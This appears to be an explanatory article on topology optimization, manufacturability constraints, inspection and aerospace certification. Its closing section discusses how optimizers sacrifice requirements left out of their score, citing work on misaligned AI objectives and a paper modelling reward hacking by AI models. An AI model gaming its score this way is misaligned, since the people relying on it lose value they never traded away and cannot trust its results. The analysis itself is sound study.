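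The usual repair today is a density filter. Before each simulation, the program replaces every density with a weighted average over a circle of radius $r$:

$$\tilde x_e=\frac{\sum_i h_{ei}\,x_i}{\sum_i h_{ei}},\qquad h_{ei}=\max\bigl(0,\;r-\text{dist}(e,i)\bigr).$$

With a radius of 1.5 elements, every square in a checkerboard has a density between 0.48 and 0.52. The checkerboard's stiffness falls from the false 50% to roughly 12.5%, so the pattern no longer has any advantage.

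The filter also blurs the edges of legitimate members, leaving a border of intermediate density that adds more weight than stiffness. Ferrari and Sigmund's program can sharpen this border with a second step, called projection:

$$\hat x_e=\frac{\tanh(\beta\eta)+\tanh\bigl(\beta(\tilde x_e-\eta)\bigr)}{\tanh(\beta\eta)+\tanh\bigl(\beta(1-\eta)\bigr)} .$$

This pushes densities above the threshold $\eta$ towards 1 and those below it towards 0. The program can increase the sharpness $\beta$ gradually during the run.

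### Ever finer members

Sigmund and Petersson optimized the same beam with 600 elements and with 5,400. The finer grid produced a different structure with many more thin members, when ideally it would have shown the same structure more smoothly. The simulator was right in this case, because dividing the material around more and smaller holes generally does make a structure stiffer. The mathematical problem therefore has no best design, since for any design there is a finer one that is slightly better.

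Anthony Michell, an Australian engineer, described such ideal structures in 1904. Suppose that a weight hangs midway between two supports, one of which can slide sideways, and that the structure has to stay above the line between them. The ideal truss looks like the upper half of a bicycle wheel, with a semicircular rim and infinitely many thin spokes that meet at the load. A builder could replace the rim with $m$ equal straight bars and keep one spoke for each joint, including the two supports. If both trusses use the same amount of material and every bar has its best thickness, their compliances are in the ratio

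$$\frac{c_m}{c_\infty}=\left(\frac{2m}{\pi}\tan\frac{\pi}{2m}\right)^{2}.$$

With two rim bars, the compliance is 62% above the ideal. With three it is 22% above, with four 11%, with six 5%, and with ten less than 2%. The search would keep adding bars forever, but those after the first few add very little stiffness. The calculation ignores joints and buckling, which both favor fewer, thicker bars. A minimum member thickness should therefore reduce stiffness only slightly, unless it leaves room for only two or three members.

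Topology optimization approaches these trusses when it has very little material to distribute. Rozvany, Zhou and Birker, in *Why multi-load topology designs based on orthogonal microstructures are in general non-optimal*, describe it as well established that the best perforated plates tend towards Michell's trusses as the share of the space they fill approaches zero. With more material, bars are no longer the best choice. Sigmund, Aage and Andreassen (2015), in *On the optimality of Michell structures*, report that designs restricted to bars are "quite far" from the greatest possible stiffness. (They called the journal version *On the (non-)optimality of Michell structures*.)

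If the radius of the density filter is a fixed length, such as 5 mm, instead of a fixed number of elements, refining the grid no longer leads to finer structures. Sigmund and Petersson were uneasy about filters that lacked a mathematical justification, because a user might get "pictures that people want to see" without knowing what problem those designs solved. Bourdin (2001) justified the density filter mathematically in *Filters in topology optimization* by showing that the filtered problem has a solution and that the computed designs approach a solution as the grid becomes finer.

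A filter does not by itself guarantee a minimum thickness, because projection can turn a narrow, faint strip into a thin solid bar. Zhou, Lazarov and colleagues, in *Minimum length scale in topology optimization by geometric constraints*, therefore constrain the filtered densities directly. In simplified form, the constraint for solid members is

$$\frac1m\sum_e I_e\,\bigl[\min(0,\;\tilde x_e-0.75)\bigr]^2\le\varepsilon ,$$

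where $I_e$ is close to 1 along the centreline of a member and close to 0 elsewhere, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. In one dimension, the filtered density at the middle of a bar reaches 0.75 only if the bar is at least as wide as the filter radius. A thinner bar violates the constraint. A matching constraint prevents gaps that are too narrow. The program has to add both late in the run, because the members need to take shape before they have centrelines.

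A minimum thickness also makes the simulation more reliable. Hermann and Noël, in a 2026 paper on controlling feature size, point out that it lets the engineer choose a grid fine enough to simulate the thinnest parts accurately. Sometimes, though, ease of manufacture is the only reason to prefer one thickness over another. Sigmund and Petersson note that under a simple pull in one direction, one thick bar is as stiff as several thin ones with the same total area.

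### Overhangs

A 3D printer can produce shapes that no mould or cutter can, but it builds a part in layers, and each new layer needs something underneath. *Overhang penalization in additive manufacturing via phase field structural topology optimization* (2021) gives the example of an upright letter T, whose crossbar would have to start in mid-air on both sides. A surface can usually support itself during printing if it is steep enough, often at least 45 degrees from the horizontal. Flatter surfaces need temporary supports, which use extra material and which someone has to remove afterwards.

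An obvious constraint limits the slope of every surface. If $\mathbf n$ is the direction in which the surface faces, $\mathbf d$ is the direction of printing and $\theta_0$ is the smallest safe angle, the condition is

$$\mathbf n\cdot\mathbf d\;\ge\;-\cos\theta_0 .$$

A flat ceiling faces straight down, so the left side is −1 and the ceiling fails.

A design can satisfy a slope constraint and still be unprintable. According to *Topology optimization for additive manufacturing with length scale, overhang, and building orientation* (2022), slope constraints tend to produce triangles that hang point-down. Both sides of the triangle are steep enough, but the printer would have to start at the tip, with nothing below it. *Reducing computational effort in topology optimization considering the deformation in additive manufacturing* (2024) adds a second constraint against shapes that are convex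 towards the ground, including these tips.

Matthijs Langelaar of Delft University of Technology instead imitated the printing process. His filter, one of several that *Graph Neural Network-Based Topology Optimization for Self-Supporting Structures in Additive Manufacturing* (2025) reviews, works upwards from the base one layer at a time. In two dimensions, the density $\xi_{i,j}$ that the printer can produce in layer $i$ and column $j$ is

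$$\xi_{i,j}=\min\Bigl(x_{i,j},\;\max\bigl(\xi_{i-1,\,j-1},\;\xi_{i-1,\,j},\;\xi_{i-1,\,j+1}\bigr)\Bigr).$$

An element can't be denser than the densest of the three elements below it. If the stem of a T is three elements wide, the first layer of the crossbar can be five wide, the next seven, and so on, which turns a flat crossbar into a wedge with 45-degree sides. The hanging triangle disappears because its tip has no support. (The program uses smooth versions of the minimum and maximum so it can still calculate gradients.) The filter runs before the simulation, so material that the printer could not deposit adds no stiffness.

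The half-wheel truss illustrates how much stiffness a part can lose when it is made printable. With three rim bars, the top bar is horizontal, so a printer could not build the truss upright without supports. With two, each bar slopes at exactly 45 degrees and the truss is printable, but its compliance is a third higher. A search would probably find a better printable design. *Self-supporting Topology Optimization for Additive Manufacturing* (2017) reports compliances "very close" to those of unconstrained designs in a range of two- and three-dimensional benchmark problems, but a part with less room for sloping members could lose more stiffness.

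The operator could also print the truss lying flat, which would eliminate its overhangs. Turning a part does not reduce its stiffness, so it makes sense to include the printing direction in the search. But some shapes overhang in every direction. The 2022 method for length scale and overhang also compares several directions and uses the one whose constraint is least restrictive. This keeps changes to the original design small, but according to the paper, it does not necessarily produce the stiffest printable part.

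### Enclosed voids

Many metal printers spread a thin layer of powder, melt the required pattern with a laser and repeat. Loose powder fills every hollow and stays trapped in any enclosed void. A person looking at the finished part might not know that it contains powder.

Closing a void can make a part much stiffer, so a score that rewards stiffness should favour closed shells if nobody has to empty them. A thin round tube with radius $r$ and wall thickness $t$ is $3(r/t)^2$ times as stiff in twisting as the same tube with a slit along its length. If the radius is ten times the wall thickness, the closed tube is 300 times as stiff.

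Whether a void is enclosed depends on the whole part, so no formula for a single element and its neighbours can detect it. One solution is to simulate a second, imaginary physical process. Suppose that voids generate heat and conduct it well, while solid material insulates and the outside of the part stays at zero degrees. The imaginary temperature $T$ then satisfies

$$-\nabla\cdot\bigl(k(x)\,\nabla T\bigr)=q\,(1-x),\qquad T=0\ \text{on the outside},$$

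where $k$ is the conductivity, high in voids and low in solid, and $q$ is the rate of heating. An open void stays cool, but an enclosed one gets very hot, so a limit on the highest temperature excludes it. The method needs another simulation at every iteration, although a temperature has only one value per point and is cheaper to compute than a displacement. *Topology optimization with a closed cavity exclusion constraint for additive manufacturing* (2021) likewise uses a fictitious physical model to rule out closed cavities.

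*Lattice Structure Optimization for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) uses a program that marks the voids at the outer surface as reachable, then spreads the mark step by step into neighbouring voids. The program penalizes $V-R_K$, where $V$ is the map of all voids and $R_K$ is the map of those reached after $K$ steps. The mark spreads only through channels wide enough for powder to get out, so a void whose only opening is a pinhole counts as closed. Presumably $K$ has to be large enough for the longest acceptable channel, or the program would penalize a void that is open but far from the surface.

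A lattice repeats the same small cell many times, and a void that is open at the edge of one cell can be closed off by the cell next to it. The 2026 method therefore tests a block of several cells.

Powder can be removed from a tube through a small hole at each end, where the hole may do little harm, so the designer does not have to slit the tube and lose most of its resistance to twisting. The stiffness lost to a constraint against enclosed voids therefore depends on whether the search can find a lightly loaded place for an opening.

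### Surfaces that no tool can reach

A milling cutter removes material from a solid block, so it has to reach every surface of the finished part. The holder behind the cutter also needs room, and neither can hit the clamps. A curved channel that a 3D printer could build easily may be impossible to mill.

A program can test this point by point. For each point $\mathbf p$ in the space that the machine has to clear, it places the tip of the tool there, tries each available orientation $R$ and measures how much of the tool overlaps something solid:

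$$A(\mathbf p)=\min_R\;\text{vol}\Bigl((\Omega\cup F)\cap(\mathbf p+R\,T)\Bigr).$$

Here $\Omega$ is the part, $F$ the clamps and $T$ the tool with its holder. If $A$ is zero, at least one orientation works. If it is positive, the machine would have to cut or hit something it shouldn't, and the optimizer uses the size of the overlap as a measure of how serious the problem is. *Topology Optimization with Accessibility Constraint for Multi-Axis Machining* (2020) includes a constraint of this type for machines with two, three and five axes. The engineer supplies the tools and clamps, so the best design for a bracket can differ between workshops.

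Providing tool access can reduce stiffness far more than providing for powder removal. If a cutter can reach the inside of a long tube only from the side, the tube needs an opening along most of its length, which again reduces its twisting stiffness by the factor of 300. If the machine can turn the part or tilt the tool, the cutter can approach from more directions and the design can keep more of its stiffness. A human designer might avoid the loss by milling the tube in two halves and joining them, but a program that designs a single solid piece cannot do this.

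### The billion-element wing

The best-known large result of topology optimization is an aircraft wing by Niels Aage and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark. An ordinary wing has long beams, called spars, that run from the fuselage to the tip, and ribs that cross them. Earlier optimizations had failed to reproduce this layout. *TopWing* (Aage, Sigmund and colleagues, 2016) quotes two possible reasons from *Aerostructural Level Set Topology Optimization for a Common Research Model Wing* (Dunning, Stanford and Kim). Either the problem had left out some physics, loads or constraints that would have led to ribs and spars, or the unfamiliar structure was a promising new direction.

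Aage suspected that the elements were too big, which he called the "Duplo problem" after the oversized toy bricks. The earlier model had about 150,000 elements with sides of up to 10 cm, too large to represent a thin rib. His wing, based on a NASA reference aircraft, had 1.08 billion elements with sides of at most 8 mm. The team optimized it for two angles of flight at cruising speed and for the load from the engine, which took one to five days on 8,000 processor cores.

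Ribs and spars appeared, though some of the ribs were curved or diagonal. They followed from the physics the team had simulated, and the program only needed enough resolution to form them. This is good evidence that a coarse model can produce an unfamiliar design even when nobody has forgotten a requirement.

*Giga-voxel computational morphogenesis for structural design* (2017) estimates that the design would be 2–5% lighter than current wings and save 40–200 tonnes of fuel per aeroplane each year. The highest fuel saving is five times the lowest, but the highest weight saving is only 2.5 times the lowest, so the fuel estimate must also depend on other assumptions.

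"It would be very hard to construct with current technologies," Aage told Cosmos, a science magazine. In his slides, he had expected industry to use the method only in "a few decades". The slides list effects that the model ignored, including vibration, the way a wing's bending changes the air forces on it, and buckling. Omitting buckling is serious when the saving is only a few percent, because thin panels in compression often need extra metal to prevent it. The estimate shows what might be possible, but I don't expect the first buildable version to achieve it. Aage's more immediate idea was for engineers to borrow features such as the curved ribs. Gareth Vio, an aerospace engineer at the University of Sydney, told Cosmos that Boeing already had a patent on curved spars.

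Baandrup, Sigmund and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the gap towards super-long suspension bridges using computational morphogenesis*, optimized the steel girder under the roadway of Turkey's Osman Gazi Bridge using a model with 2.1 billion elements. The raw design was too complicated for the construction industry to build, so the team drew a simplified version made of flat and curved plates. It had six cross-walls per section instead of five, four of them curved towards the hanging cables, and some added lengthwise panels.

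This version was 12.7% lighter than the conventional girder, and 28.4% lighter after a second program adjusted its plate thicknesses. A similar adjustment had made the conventional girder 13.8% lighter, so it is fairer to compare the two adjusted girders, of which the new one is about 17% lighter.

Lazarov, Wang and Sigmund (2016) had warned in *Length scale and manufacturability in density-based topology optimization* that changing an optimized design afterwards can "completely destroy the optimality". The bridge is a partial counterexample. The engineers changed almost everything except the main idea, but then optimized the simplified design again, and this second optimization produced more than half of the total saving. They still had to check buckling, fatigue and wind vibration in detail and work out how much the curved plates would add to the construction cost.

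### Several constraints at once

An engineer who wants to print a real part needs most of these repairs together, and they can conflict. The 2022 method combines minimum and maximum member sizes with a slope limit and a choice of printing direction. It controls thickness by comparing the design with slightly thinner and thicker versions of itself, and the slope limit can conflict with some of these versions. It can also fail at inward-facing corners. According to the paper, the method improves printability but does not guarantee that a part will support itself.

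Newer work still often treats only a few constraints at a time. The 2025 neural-network method concentrates on overhangs. The 2026 lattice method handles overhangs, enclosed voids and narrow powder channels together, which helps because removing an overhang can also close a channel. But it only penalizes violations, so the final design can still trap a small amount of powder if the violation adds enough stiffness.

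Separate methods also usually handle printing and machining constraints, although many printed metal parts need both processes. A printed bracket may need milling for accurate bolt holes and flat mating surfaces, and the machinist needs somewhere to clamp it. A program that applies only the printing constraints can easily remove the one flat area the machinist could have clamped, or leave no room for an inspector's probe.

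## Optimized parts that cannot be inspected or certified

A workshop may be able to print and machine an optimized bracket that no airline can use, because nobody can check it for flaws. Metal printing can leave pores, unmelted powder, or gaps where a layer did not fuse to the one below. According to *Powder Bed Fusion Additive Manufacturing Process for Aircraft Engine Parts*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's June 2023 guidance, these gaps tend to lie flat and may be only one or two layers thick. At a typical layer thickness of 0.04 mm, a gap several millimetres across could be less than 0.1 mm high.

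### How inspectors look for flaws

Non-destructive inspection means finding such flaws without damaging the part. The simplest method is visual inspection, which requires a line of sight to every surface. With a borescope, a small camera on a flexible cable, an inspector can see around some corners but not through a dense tangle of branches.

To find fine cracks, an inspector coats the part with fluorescent dye, washes off the excess and looks under ultraviolet light for dye seeping back out of the cracks. The inspector therefore has to be able to coat, wash and see every surface. Rough printed surfaces hold dye everywhere, so the whole area glows. Inside a lattice, washing is even harder and the outer struts block the view. Dye also can't reveal a flaw that doesn't reach the surface.

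Ultrasonic inspection can find buried flaws by sending a pulse of sound into the metal from a probe and recording the echoes. Even a very thin gap reflects most of the sound if it lies across the beam, so this method suits the flat gaps that printing produces, as long as the probe can face them.

Curved surfaces make this difficult because sound bends when it enters metal, by the same law of refraction as light in a lens. It travels at about 1,480 metres per second in water, which often carries the sound from the probe to the part, and at about 6,100 in titanium. The angles on either side of the surface therefore obey

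$$\sin\theta_{\text{metal}}=\frac{6100}{1480}\,\sin\theta_{\text{water}} .$$

If a sound beam meets a metal surface tilted 5 degrees from head-on, it enters the metal at 21 degrees to the surface's perpendicular, so the beam swings by 16 degrees. Beyond a tilt of about 14 degrees, the main wave does not enter, though a slower kind still can. An inspector can scan a flat plate with one setting, but on a curved branch the right setting changes from point to point. Where branches meet, echoes from the far surfaces can hide echoes from a flaw. Sound also barely crosses from metal into air, so in a lattice it mostly stays in the strut it entered and the struts joined to it.

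Computed tomography (CT) doesn't need direct access. The machine takes X-ray images from many angles, and a computer combines them into a three-dimensional picture. But enough X-rays have to get through. If $I_0$ enter a thickness $t$ of metal, the number that emerge is

$$I=I_0\,e^{-\mu t},$$

where $\mu$ depends on the metal and the energy of the X-rays. A part made of thin branches can still have 50 mm of metal in line at some angles. In a nickel alloy, only about 0.15% of X-rays at 200 kiloelectronvolts would get through that much metal, compared with about 8% at 1,000. But a flat gap 0.08 mm high, seen from above, changes the brightness by about 1% at the lower energy and only 0.4% at the higher one. Seen from the side it gives a stronger signal, but in a line less than a tenth of a millimetre wide.

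The FAA also notes that more powerful systems generally produce images with lower resolution. Resolution also falls as the part gets wider. If a part 200 mm wide fills a detector 2,000 pixels across, each pixel covers 0.1 mm, which is more than the height of the gap. A large part can therefore be hard to scan even if its walls are thin.

### How hard a part is to inspect

In 2014, Evgueni Todorov and colleagues graded printed parts for the US Air Force by how hard their shapes are to inspect. Their five groups, from easiest to hardest, are simple parts, optimized versions of standard parts, parts with embedded features, parts shaped around their design constraints (including topology-optimized ones), and free-form lattices. *Nondestructive Inspection of Additive Manufactured Parts in the Aerospace Industry*, from the US defence information centre DSIAC, uses a similar grading. Its first two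 groups need no new inspection technology, though fewer methods work on the second. The third contains parts with internal tubes or channels, which a cutter could not have made in one piece. For lattices, CT is often the only one of the four methods that can image most of the metal.

Inspectors who can see the metal can still miss flaws in it. Engineers measure an inspection's reliability by its probability of detection, which *Perspective on Nondestructive Evaluation of Additive Manufactured Components* (2020) describes for aircraft in service. A common target is the flaw size that inspectors find at least 90% of the time, established with 95% confidence. The simplest way to show this is to make 29 flaws of that size and find all of them. If the true rate were only 90%, the chance of finding all 29 would be $0.9^{29}$, or less than 5%.

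Those flaws have to be made in representative metal. *Computed Tomography Inspection and Analysis for Additive Manufacturing Components* describes scans of printed and machined test pieces with identical deliberate flaws, a comparison that isolates the effect of printing. The FAA wants such pieces made with nearly the same settings as the final part. It also cautions against measuring CT's ability to detect flaws too early in the design process, because later changes of shape can alter the result. Topology optimization may change the shape hundreds of times, so an inspector can reliably say what CT will detect only for the final shape.

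Poor inspection also makes a part heavier. In a damage-tolerance analysis, engineers assume that the part already contains the largest flaw an inspector could miss, and calculate whether it would grow into a dangerous crack. The stress intensity at the tip of a crack of size $a$ is

$$K=Y\sigma\sqrt{\pi a},$$

where $\sigma$ is the stress in the surrounding metal and $Y$ depends on the shape of the crack and the part. If inspectors can only rule out flaws larger than 2 mm instead of 0.5 mm, the stress has to be halved to keep $K$ the same. A bar in tension then needs twice as much metal, which could easily cancel the weight saved by optimizing it.

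### What NASA requires

NASA (2021) sets the rules for printed spaceflight parts in NASA-STD-6030, and NASA (2026) has since revalidated a companion standard that supports it. NASA-STD-6030 puts a part in Class A if its failure would cause a serious hazard or end the mission, in Class C if its failure would hardly matter, and in Class B otherwise. *Role of NDE and In-Situ Process Monitoring in Managing Risk of AM* explains that NASA requires inspection of the full surface and volume of every part except those with negligible risk.

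Engineers also have to score the risk that comes from printing a Class A or B part. For metal parts made by melting powder with a laser, the questions are roughly these:

| Question | Points for "no" |
|---|---|
| Can inspectors reliably check every surface and volume, or can a proof test replace the inspection? | 5 |
| Can the workshop remove the as-printed surface wherever fatigue matters? | 3 |
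| Can it reach every surface that touched a temporary support and remove the rough layer? | 3 |
| Are the walls at least eight laser tracks thick? | 2 |
| Are the critical regions free of temporary supports? | 2 |

A part that scores five points or more is high risk, so a single volume that nobody can inspect or proof-test is enough to put it in that category. A branching part could be high risk even if it can be inspected perfectly, because rough surfaces that no tool can reach may add six points.

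Optimized parts also tend to do badly on NASA's other measure, how heavily the loads stress the part. To count as lightly stressed, a metal part needs at least 30% more breaking strength than the normal safety factor requires, and its repeated stresses must stay below 80% of the fatigue limit, or 60% where the surface is as printed. A search that minimises weight under a strength limit removes metal until at least some of the structure has no such margin left, though a search for stiffness may leave more. A least-weight Class A part with a hidden volume will therefore usually fall into the subclass with both high stress and high printing risk.

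The alternative to inspection in NASA's first question is a proof test, in which engineers load the part beyond its service loads and check that it survives. At every location, the stress in the test has to exceed the stress in service by a set factor. This is difficult to achieve in an optimized part that must carry several loads, because the search may have added some members for only one of them. A single test load would leave members added for other loads almost unstressed. NASA calls it "non-trivial" to show that a proof test would expose every flaw of a given size.

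A project can also ask NASA's materials specialists and technical authority to accept a departure from the rules. If the part is Class C, the project can keep the shape, because NASA drops the inspection requirement for that class and accepts six tensile test pieces to qualify the process and two more in each production run. For more important complex parts, NASA is studying whether sensors in the printer could supplement inspection after printing. Interpreting the sensors' signals is the hardest problem so far.

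### What aviation regulators require

The FAA guidance for engine parts is voluntary, and a company may propose another way to meet the regulations. A company that follows the guidance decides the largest flaw each area of the part can tolerate before choosing an inspection method. If a surface is too rough for that method, the FAA prefers smoothing it to switching to a method that copes with roughness but is worse at finding the flaw. The FAA also treats inspection as only one part of the evidence, along with control of the printing process, proof tests, and cutting up sample parts. Companies following the guidance have to test specimens with the same thin walls, holes and rough surfaces as the real part, and lower the part's assumed strength accordingly.

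The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious. Its *Additive Manufacturing* (2025) limits detailed policy to parts whose failure would not affect continued safe flight, which are Classes C and D in a separate four-class system. More critical parts must still meet the ordinary airworthiness requirements, and EASA expects that gathering the knowledge and data to certify them in the near future will be particularly challenging.

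EASA's *Supplemental Document to Certification Memorandum Additive Manufacturing* (2025) says that "mathematically optimised structures" require particular attention when they rely on internal features nobody can inspect, and warns that minimum-weight designs may fail in new ways. For instance, a part always sized for a single large load might fail first from fatigue once it is lightened. Fatigue and damage tolerance had their own working group at a joint event, where FAA and EASA (2024) noted that both have long been among the harder things to establish for parts that depend heavily on how they are made.

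These rules all allow unusual shapes, but they require evidence that becomes harder to collect as the shape gets more complicated. Industry is working on this, and AIA's *Recommended Guidance for Certification of AM Components* (2025), from the US aerospace manufacturers' association, adds methods for developing design data for more critical parts.

### Why a least-weight structure has no spare load path

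If inspectors might miss a crack, engineers would like the structure to survive it. The lightest structure usually can't. Suppose that a truss has to carry one fixed load and that each bar is just thick enough for its own force. If bar $i$ has length $L_i$ and carries a force $F_i$, and the material can bear a stress $\sigma$, the truss needs a volume of

$$V=\sum_i \frac{L_i\,|F_i|}{\sigma}.$$

The forces also have to balance at every joint, which gives a set of linear equations and makes the problem a linear program. By a standard result, at least one of its best solutions uses only bars whose forces the equations determine uniquely. If such a truss loses any loaded bar, the others cannot balance the load, however thick they are. Adding another bar would not reduce the weight, so an optimizer that minimizes only weight need not add one. Layzell's evolved NOT gate had the same weakness,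 since removing any one of its eight transistors made it fail.

A structure that has to carry several loads may have some redundancy, because bars intended for one load can help with another. But the search does not ensure that these bars are in the right places or thick enough.

### Scoring the design with pieces missing

Fail-safe topology optimization changes the score to include damage. The program removes one region, calculates the compliance of what remains, puts the region back and removes the next. It then minimises the worst result:

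$$\min_x\;\max_k\; \mathbf f^{T}\mathbf u_k \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf K_k(x)\,\mathbf u_k=\mathbf f ,$$

with the usual limit on material. Here $\mathbf K_k$ is the stiffness of the structure without region $k$, and $\mathbf u_k$ is how far it then moves. This is worst-case scoring again, with missing pieces in place of flight conditions.

Jansen, Lombaert and colleagues introduced this approach to topology optimization in 2014, using a damaged patch of fixed size that could appear almost anywhere. Each iteration then needs nearly as many simulations as there are elements, so a modest grid of 300 by 100 elements could need about 30,000 instead of one. In 2016, Ming Zhou and Raphael Fleury objected to the amount of computation and proposed a version with far fewer damage cases for industrial use. A patch narrower than a member removes only part of it, so the search can protect a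 structure by making members wide instead of adding more of them.

The simplest estimate of the extra weight comes from a load hanging on $n$ equal, parallel bars. If any $n-1$ of them must be able to carry it, the total metal increases by a factor of

$$\frac{n}{n-1}.$$

Two bars need twice the metal of a design with no redundancy, three need 50% more, and five need 25% more.

The penalty also depends on the layout. Suppose a bracket has two bars that slope at 45 degrees from a wall, one upwards and one downwards, and meet at the load. It collapses if either bar breaks. With a third, horizontal bar between them, any two can hold the load, but making all three thick enough takes 2.5 times the original metal. The bracket can also survive a break if each original bar is doubled, which takes twice the original metal, or replaced with three thinner ones, which takes 1.5 times. These figures again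 ignore joints and buckling.

A structure made of many thin bars is hard to inspect, and redundancy works only if someone notices the first broken bar before a second one fails. Fail-safe design therefore still needs inspection, although a severed bar is easier to find than a tiny crack.

The calculation removes one region at a time, as if failures were independent, but if the whole structure comes out of one printer, a bad batch of powder or a faulty laser could weaken every bar. EASA says regulators are unlikely, as a first step, to accept a Class A part whose backup load paths are all printed.

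### Adding inspection to the search

Some of what inspectors need can be calculated. The test for tool access in milling also works for a probe if the program uses the probe's shape instead of the cutter's. A design that already meets the milling constraint will often pass, since a slim probe can usually reach the places that a cutter and its holder can. Visual inspection only needs a clear straight line from the surface to the outside.

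For X-rays, the program could add up the metal along each ray. If a ray passes through point $\mathbf p$ in direction $\mathbf d$, the constraint is

$$\int x(\mathbf p+s\,\mathbf d)\,ds\;\le\;\ell_{\max},$$

where $x$ is the density used in topology optimization and $\ell_{\max}$ is the most metal that the machine can see through. The left side changes smoothly with the densities, so a gradient-based search could use it. A single X-ray image needs only one suitable direction, but CT needs the limit to hold for nearly all the directions from which the machine takes images.

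A more flexible approach would reduce the allowable stress wherever inspection is poor. If $a(\mathbf p)$ is the largest flaw that inspectors could miss at $\mathbf p$, and $K_{\max}$ is the highest stress intensity the material can safely bear, the formula for cracks gives

$$\sigma(\mathbf p)\;\le\;\frac{K_{\max}}{Y\sqrt{\pi\,a(\mathbf p)}} .$$

The search could then place a member deep inside a part, but would have to make it thicker. The quantity $a(\mathbf p)$ is hard to determine because inspectors measure it on real pieces, while the search requires values for shapes that nobody has made.

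### Optimized and printed parts that have flown

Optimized parts do get certified. In 2002, Lars Krog, Alastair Tucker and Gerrit Rollema described how Airbus used topology optimization to design ribs for the front edge of the A380's wing. The first optimization minimized compliance but ignored buckling, so the engineers treated its result as a layout and used a second optimization to set the detailed dimensions. The resulting open ribs could be cut by a milling machine and seen by an inspector. The engineers had thus added the missing requirements before certification. The evolved antenna on NASA's ST5 satellites was even easier to check, since it was a bent wire in plain view and the team could measure its performance directly.

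Printed parts are already used on certified aircraft. EASA describes several early examples but does not say that topology optimization shaped any of them, so they are better evidence about printing than about optimized shapes. One is a titanium sensor bracket that Liebherr-Aerospace makes for the nose landing gear of the Airbus A350. Three brackets help show whether the gear is down and locked, and the other two are conventionally machined. Inspectors check the printed bracket by eye, with dye and with X-rays. Liebherr also tested a few hundred samples to qualify the material, and cut up an early part to examine the metal inside.

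Another example is a titanium link that helps hold the anti-icing ring in an engine's air inlet. There are nine links, and no more than four may be printed. If all four printed links broke, the remaining five would each carry 1.8 times their normal load, assuming they share it equally. The surrounding structure hides the links after assembly, so maintenance crews check the first aircraft regularly with borescopes. The developers tested more than 350 specimens, cut up nine finished links and pulled three more until they broke.

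Small printed inserts guide cooling air inside the turbine vanes of a Safran helicopter engine. X-rays show the metal, and an airflow test confirms that the holes pass the right amount of air, which is the insert's only purpose. The insert carries no significant mechanical load, so the airflow test covers much more of what matters than it would for a bracket.

Each of these parts has an approval that covers only one printer, identified by serial number. The companies gave up much of the freedom that printing offers to get evidence that regulators would accept. EASA expects that some of these precautions may prove excessive for low-criticality parts once people have more experience.

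## Why optimization violates requirements left out of the score

Optimized brackets are often hard to inspect, even though a score that leaves out inspection does not reward this. Two mechanisms, trade-off and selection on error, produce many results of this kind. In a trade-off, making a bracket easy to inspect may reduce its stiffness, so a search for stiffness sacrifices ease of inspection. In selection on error, the simulator may overrate some designs, and a search for the highest score tends to find them.

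### Trade-off

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, considered a system with $n$ variables whose objective depends on only $k$ of them. In *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), a comment on the website Edge, he claimed that an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable.

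The word "often" matters because leaving a variable out of the score doesn't by itself push it anywhere. A search for stiffness leaves a bracket's colour alone, for example, because changing the colour doesn't improve the score. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts that the claim is likely to hold when an optimizer pushes the scored variables to unusual values, but finds it "not immediately obvious" when those variables only need plausible values.

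Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of the claim by assuming that everything people want competes for the same resources. They describe a state of the world by $L$ attributes, $s_1,\dots,s_L$, and assume the following:

- The true value $U(s)$ is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A state is possible only if $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and also rises with every attribute. Having more of anything therefore uses up some of a shared allowance.
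- Each attribute $i$ has a lowest possible value $b_i$.
- The score is continuous, depends on only $J<L$ of the attributes, and rises with each of those.
- The optimizer changes the state gradually, stays within the possible states and eventually gets the score as high as it can go.

Under these assumptions, if the state settles, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimizer could improve the score by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed allowance to raise a scored one, so the state would not have settled.

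Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this may not be a bad outcome, because the minimum may be acceptable. Their main theorem gives the conditions for serious harm, in which the true value ends below any chosen level. A large enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or worse than any chosen standard, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

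The paper's own example is milder than its theorem because the loss has a limit. A website recommends content, and its owners care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. The highest total is 20, with each attribute at 5. Optimizing only revenue and engagement quality gives about 7.07 for each and zero for the other two, a total of about 14.1. The omitted attributes stop at zero because negative numbers also have positive squares, so lowering them further would leave less of the 100 for revenue and engagement.

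The same thing happens with two attributes of a bracket. Suppose that its stiffness $x$ and its ease of inspection $y$ share a budget, $x+y=10$, and that its true value is

$$\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}.$$

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of either attribute adds less value than the one before. An even split gives the highest possible value, $2\sqrt5=4.47$. If the score is $\sqrt x$ alone, the search puts the whole budget into stiffness, and the bracket's value is only $\sqrt{10}=3.16$.

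If the search starts at $x=1$ and $y=9$, the bracket is initially worth 4. Adding stiffness raises its value until $x=5$, then lowers it back to 4 at $x=9$. The last unit of budget reduces the value to 3.16, a bigger loss than the previous four units caused together. An engineer who checked the design at $x=9$ would find a bracket no worse than the original and might let the search continue.

Even this formula is unrealistic for an aircraft part, because it lets stiffness compensate for a complete lack of inspection. If nobody can certify the bracket without inspecting it, a product such as $xy$ is more realistic. An even split then gives 25, and putting everything into stiffness gives zero.

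Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, study a less extreme optimizer, one that still gives some weight to requirements missing from the score. They have in mind an AI model that has partly absorbed what people want. If $w_i$ is the true importance of requirement $i$ and $r_i$ is its weight in the score, the optimizer acts as if its importance were

$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the score includes it},\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if not},\end{cases}$$

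where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the score drives its behaviour. Omitted requirements get too little effort but need not fall to zero.

With $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and all other weights equal to 1, the bracket optimizer maximises $\sqrt x+\tfrac12\sqrt y$. It chooses $x=8$ and $y=2$, for a true value of 4.24. Giving inspection half its proper weight recovers more than four-fifths of the value lost when inspection is left out. A lens program contains no information about what people want, so its $\lambda$ is 1.

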